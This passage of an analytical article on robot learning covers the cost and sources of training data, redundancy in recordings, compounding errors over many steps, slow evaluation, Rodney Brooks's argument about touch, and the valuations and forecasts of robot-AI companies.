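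The price of human video gives another way to judge the gap. Yi (易, 2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("For 10 yuan an hour, she sold herself to robots"), reports that recordings made without a robot sell in China for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. At those prices, 877 million hours would cost 88 to 263 billion yuan, or very roughly $13 billion to $38 billion. A Chinese brokerage expects the market for first-person video to reach 103 billion yuan in 2030, which would buy between 340 million and 1 billion hours that year at the same prices. The forecast may be far too high, and Yi says nobody has authoritative figures even for today's market.

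Usable data may also cost more than those prices suggest. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an industry expert's estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At that rate, the full 877 million hours would cost $75 billion to $100 billion. Automatic labeling could lower the cost considerably. Xiaomi used a vision-language model to describe what happened in each segment of its gripper recordings, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that labeling the whole collection of more than 100,000 hours took about two weeks.

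### Where the hours could come from

Most of the figures below are from *Physical AI*, which compares the cost of each method and what its data lack. The figures come from separate studies with different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of relative cost.

| Source | Cost and yield | What the data lack |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | About $20,000 for a two-armed system; 135 demonstrations per hour in one study | Natural speed, a good sense of touch |
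| Exoskeleton worn on the arms | About $600; 5.7 seconds for a task that took 17.3 by remote operation | Most force feedback |
| Hand-held gripper | A few hundred dollars; about 117 demonstrations per person-hour | The arm's joint positions, forces |
| First-person video | A camera and a small wage; 1,400 demonstrations per hour in the same study as remote operation | Robot commands, forces |
| Simulation | The equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours | Accurate contact and friction |
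| Robots at work | A by-product of paid work | Variety |

Remote operation gives the most relevant data, because it records the robot that will later do the task, but each hour of recording occupies a robot and a person. One academic project needed 50 people at 13 institutions to collect 76,000 recordings in a year. Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot touches and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of what they record is useful.

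**Video of people** is growing fastest because it needs no robot. Yi describes a garment factory that pays its workers an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour to wear a head-mounted camera while they sew. JD.com plans to enlist up to 600,000 people. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, pays the public for videos of household chores and has received 37.5 million clips. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports that Indian factories are asking workers to wear cameras for the same purpose. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a start-up that pays gig workers to film physical tasks and whose customers include three frontier AI laboratories.

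Goldberg doubts that ordinary internet video can help much. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but nobody can reliably recover the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers and objects from a flat image. Tracking the head and hands during recording avoids part of this problem. Researchers are also working on the harder task of recovering motion from video recorded without tracking. CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes a system that can use any video focused on a person handling an object.

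A person's hand still differs from a robot's gripper, and how much that matters depends on the robot. In one study, researchers built a robot to resemble a person and recorded both with the same sensors. An extra hour of human data improved the policy more than an extra hour of robot data. With a less similar robot, the extra hour of robot data could easily help more.

**Simulation** has worked very well for walking. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* recounts how Figure used millions of simulated attempts to teach a virtual copy of its robot to walk, after which the real robot could walk too. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes during contact. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. But simulated data can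 be useful without being perfect. On four tasks with closely matched real and simulated setups, fewer than 1,600 simulated samples were as good as 200 real ones. At that ratio, a simulator that generates hundreds of hours of data per hour is well worth using, though the ratio would probably be worse for tasks with complicated contact.

Goldberg himself prefers data from **robots at work**. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sorts packages in warehouses. Over four years, its machines collected 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages. This is far more than the one year in his estimate of the gap, but it covers a narrow task. General-purpose robots would provide more varied data, but they don't exist yet. Goldberg therefore wants companies to start with one profitable task, such as sorting or driving, and expand into related ones.

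Such robots have to be reliable before they have learned much, so Goldberg would combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which uses separate modules for planning, geometry and control that people can understand and test. People step in when the robot gets stuck. He says Ambi and the robotaxi company Waymo both work this way. Driving shows what data from working machines might allow. In a study with 500,000 hours of driving, performance and the loss both improved as compute grew. However, cars collect such data simply by being driven, a large advantage over robot arms.

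### Recordings that repeat themselves

A thousand hours of robot data usually contain much less than a thousand hours of new information. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, one demonstration of folding a towel looks much like the next, and many demonstrations come from the same room. *Physical AI* concludes that much of a robot dataset acts like repeated data.

The formula that *Mind to Hand* borrowed from language modeling shows what repetition costs. If a network sees U hours of distinct data and then goes through them R more times, the effective amount of data is

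$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Suppose U is 1,000 hours and R* is 10. Nine extra passes give a total of 10,000 hours of training, but they are worth only about 6,900 hours of new data. With any number of passes, the network can never get more than 11,000 hours' worth. New recordings of an old task are not exact copies, so they should be worth more than this, but less than recordings of something new.

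Discarding some of the training data often does not hurt a robot's performance. *FrameSkip* (2026) kept 20% of the distinct frames, favoring moments when the action changed or the gripper opened or closed, and average success on three simulated benchmarks rose from 66.5% to 76.2%. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) used only every fourth to eighth frame from some of its largest collections to keep them from outweighing smaller, more varied ones. Another study matched the best published results on a simulated benchmark with less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen for their effect on performance.

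Repetition can also make a scaling curve misleading. *WorldToken* (2026) trained policies of five sizes on simulated kitchen tasks. With 58 times as much data, prediction error fell by 47% to 57%, with faster declines for larger models, and success rates rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. But a larger model's lower error did not always bring a comparable gain in success, and the paper suggests that extra data may partly reinforce behavior the policy already has. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) adds that robot recordings are much narrower than web data, so training the whole network on them can erode what it learned from images and text.

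Web text is very repetitive too, which weakens the contrast. Vedder notes that removing repeated passages, cookie notices and similar material cut one web collection from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, so nearly nine tenths of it was of little use. But the web kept supplying new material, since almost every new page contained something the model had not seen. A robotics company has to plan for that variety. Earlier results on new rooms and objects suggest that variety helps, and the same seems to hold for robot bodies. In a study of walking on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies, adding new bodies helped much more than adding data for the existing ones.

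### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and the robot completes each with probability *p*. If one failure ruins the task and failures are independent, the robot succeeds with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Success per step | Task of 50 steps | Task of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

A policy that gets 99% of its steps right therefore fails two tasks in five. Raising its per-step accuracy to 99.9% means cutting errors tenfold, which would take more than 2,000 times as much data if the error rate falls with data as a power law with an exponent of 0.3.

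The time a robot spends off course grows faster than the length of the task. If each step has a 1% chance of a slip, and a slip leaves the robot lost for the rest of the task, as can happen with an imitation policy, the robot spends an average of 11 steps off course in a 50-step task. In a 100-step task, it averages 37, more than three times as many.

Language models have a milder version of the problem. Vedder says that early chat models treated their own wrong answers as evidence in later turns, and that reinforcement learning mostly fixed this. A language model can also reread and correct its work, but a robot that breaks a glass cannot undo the damage.

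The best reply is that a robot doesn't need near-perfect steps if it can recover from mistakes. Suppose it notices nine out of ten failures and retries the step once, with the same 99% chance of success. Its effective success rate per step rises to 99.89%, and it completes 94.7% of 50-step tasks. Without retries, cutting the failure rate of each step tenfold would give 95.1%.

Robots can be trained directly to recover from mistakes. In a method called DAgger, the robot acts on its own, people show it what it should have done in the situations it reached, and those corrections join the training data. Reinforcement learning can also teach recovery. *Physical AI* describes a system in which several real robots send experience and human corrections to one central learner. One robot took about 174 minutes to reach 80% success, and four took 72. Four robots learned only 2.4 times as fast as one,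 but a company with a large fleet could still gain a lot. People must supervise the robots, which is practical for a few tasks but much less so for thousands.

### Slow tests

A laboratory can test a language model on thousands of questions overnight, but robot tests have to run in real time. *Mind to Hand* used 10 attempts, a common number, for most comparisons on its fine-tuning tasks. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 44% to 97%. With 80 successes in 100 attempts, the interval is still 71% to 87%.

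Showing that a robot is reliable takes far longer. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester has to watch about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours for one task. If the developers change the policy, the tester has to start again.

Results are also hard to compare between laboratories. *Mind to Hand* says that robotics lacks benchmarking standards. In its extreme example, a policy that memorized one recorded movement could score perfectly if the test placed every object exactly as in the recording. A success rate therefore means little without details of how the test differed from the training data. Lighting, gripper wear and the scorer's judgment can also affect the rate.

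Careful methods can fix some of this. The Toyota Research Institute used blind trials, on real robots and in simulation, to compare a policy pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The pretrained policy needed three to five times less data for each new task when it was fine-tuned, but results were mixed without fine-tuning. Deployed robots can provide evidence with less effort, because Ambi's machines in effect run a new test with every package. This works best where a sensor can detect success, such as whether a gripper is holding something. In one such project, robots made more than 580,000 grasp attempts and learned to pick up unfamiliar objects with a 96% success rate.

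These remedies make evaluation less of a barrier for a company with many robots and a narrow task, but nobody yet has a test that is both fast and convincing for a general-purpose robot in people's homes.

### What video leaves out

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner and has built humanoid robots since 1992, thinks most companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. He argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that skilled handling depends on touch, which video doesn't record. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive pressure receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Muscles and tendons also sense force.

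He illustrates the point with an experiment from Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled to turn one around and took about four times as long.

Brooks also argues more generally that learning worked for speech recognition, image recognition and language models because engineers had already prepared the signals in ways suited to human senses. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of speech a listener needs, cameras and image formats preserve what a viewer needs, and writing had already broken language into symbols. No such technology exists for touch, which people have no standard way to record, send and play back. If he is right, even a million more hours of hand movements recorded without touch will not supply the missing information.

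His match example doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the woman did light the match, using her eyes, the remaining sensation in her hand and a lifetime of practice. A robot with worse fingertips than hers might therefore also manage, but more slowly. Many useful tasks are less demanding. Brooks accepts that a robot can fold a towel using cameras and a simple gripper, and Dyna Robotics' video-pretrained model even learned to turn a key in a lockbox.

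His case is stronger for tasks with tight tolerances. Touch sensors might extend what a policy can learn, as the wrist camera did in Xu and colleagues' precision experiments, and more video would not replace those sensors. Video sellers recognize this weakness too, since Yi lists force and touch among what first-person recordings cannot recover.

Some researchers have begun recording touch. One public dataset contains over 110,000 sequences with force, sound and touch data. Brooks praises a device from MIT that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove, so that the robot's touch sensors record contact while the person feels some of the force at the joints. So his objection is to the kind of data companies buy. But if touch proves essential, companies will have to record many of their hours of data again with more expensive equipment.

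Brooks doubts that better data would be enough. He suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas most policies go straight from sensing to action. The subtasks that π0.5 generates are a rough plan, but π0.5 does not use touch to adjust them as he describes.

### Who is paying, and for what

Investors value several robot-learning companies in the billions of dollars, although most have little or no revenue. The most prominent is Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0. It was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina (2026) in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. Dina also reports that a rival, Skild AI, was earning revenue in September at a rate of more than $100 million a year. The other figures in the table come from Dina (2026),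 in *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot*, Dotson (2026), in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation*, and SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026).

| Company | Latest reported funding | Valuation | Main bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | At least $1 billion, in talks (October 2026) | About $20 billion | One model for robots that other companies build |
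| Skild AI | – | $14 billion (January 2026) | General software for robot learning |
| Genesis AI | $500 million (November 2026) | $3.5 billion | Its own hands, data glove, simulator and model |
| Generalist | $400 million (June 2026) | $2 billion | Pretraining on very large collections of human movement |
| Humanoid | $152 million (July 2026) | $1.35 billion | Human-like robots for factories |

These bets would pay off under different conditions. Physical Intelligence needs a model that transfers between robot bodies, and customers who can turn it into products. In October 2026 it let outside developers start adapting its models to their own robots. It wrote that construction, surgery and warehouse automation "each requires an entire company". A good general model could therefore succeed while other companies earn most of the profit.

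Genesis AI is betting that a robot's hands and the device that records human movement have to match. *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (Voss, 2026) describes robot hands the size of a person's and a glove that records how people use their own, so less is lost when a movement is transferred from a person to a robot. If Brooks is right about hands, this approach has a better chance of working than one built on ordinary video. It also costs more, and a rival that succeeds with simple grippers could make the extra hardware unnecessary.

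Generalist relies on broad pretraining so that each new task needs little additional data. An engineer told The Robot Report that its staff collected between 2 and 80 hours of data per task for one public demonstration. Eighty hours is two working weeks, so if those tasks are typical, adding a task already takes little effort. It is still unclear whether the robot then works reliably enough for a customer to pay for it.

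Skild's revenue shows that robot software can already sell. But its $14 billion valuation is up to 140 times its yearly revenue, so its investors must expect much faster growth. Physical Intelligence's investors have no revenue on which to base a valuation.

### What each side predicts

Vedder expects robot learning to follow the path of language models. He thinks the field is now roughly where language models were between 2019 and 2024, learning by imitation from larger and better-chosen datasets. He calls it "science rich and data poor" because researchers already know that scale and data quality matter but have no equivalent of the web. He argues that imitation alone will not make robots reliable and that people cannot correct a policy by hand for every new task.

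He is highly confident in one solution, which he calls real to sim to real. Developers would copy real situations into a conventional physics simulator, let the policy practice there by reinforcement learning, and return it to the real robot. Language models improved this way on mathematics and code, where attempts are easy to make and a computer can check the answer. His forecast would be wrong if policies kept losing their skill in real physical contact, which is Goldberg's complaint about simulation. It would also be wrong if learning directly on fleets of real robots worked better, and the experiment with four robots shows that this is at least possible.

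Potter, more cautiously, treats both the source of robot data and the amount a general-purpose robot needs as open questions, and doesn't argue that the shortage of data makes the project hopeless. It seems right to treat Goldberg's number the same way, since nobody knows whether a capable robot needs 100,000 years of experience, 1,000 or 10.

Goldberg accepts Sutton's bitter lesson and expects learning from data to surpass engineering eventually. He disagrees with the optimists about the timing, and worries that the public and investors won't wait. He thinks the safest plan for the next few years is to put engineered robots to work and learn from the data they record. He has a commercial interest in this plan, since it describes Ambi's business. The clearest evidence against his view would be a general-purpose robot that learned mainly from human video and simulation, without years of commercial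 service by simpler machines. The Robot Report notes that roboticists from several universities have published a companion debate on the same question, and that they are divided.

Brooks's prediction is the easiest to check. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. A profitable deployment before September 2035 would prove him wrong, although people may disagree about what counts as minimal dexterity. He too has a stake, because his company builds wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked why it bothers when humanoids will soon take over. Scientific American contrasts his forecast with that of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that this was "a few-years-away problem" and less than five years from a solution. By March 2030 it should be clear whether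 Huang was too optimistic.

Companies that are already scaling base their case on their own measurements. Xiaomi's researchers say that recordings made without robots remove the data bottleneck. Figure expects everyday video to transfer because its robots see and move much as people do. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 used more than 400,000 hours of first-person video, and Yi reports that average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

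If performance stopped improving as data grew, that would be evidence against the companies' position, but it might not be conclusive. *Physical AI* warns that missing sensors, an inadequate model or a poor training objective can also cause a plateau, so a company could always blame one of these and keep spending. Forecasting success rates before a larger training run would be a better test.

The disagreement about timing matters because data and models lose value at different rates. A model may be obsolete within a year, while a recording of a person loading a dishwasher can train whatever architecture comes next, which favors buying recordings early. But EconoTimes reports that data made for one customer can be hard to sell to another, and NVIDIA now gives away 100,000 hours of data. An investor who expects touch to matter also has a reason to wait, because nobody can add touch data to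 a video afterwards.
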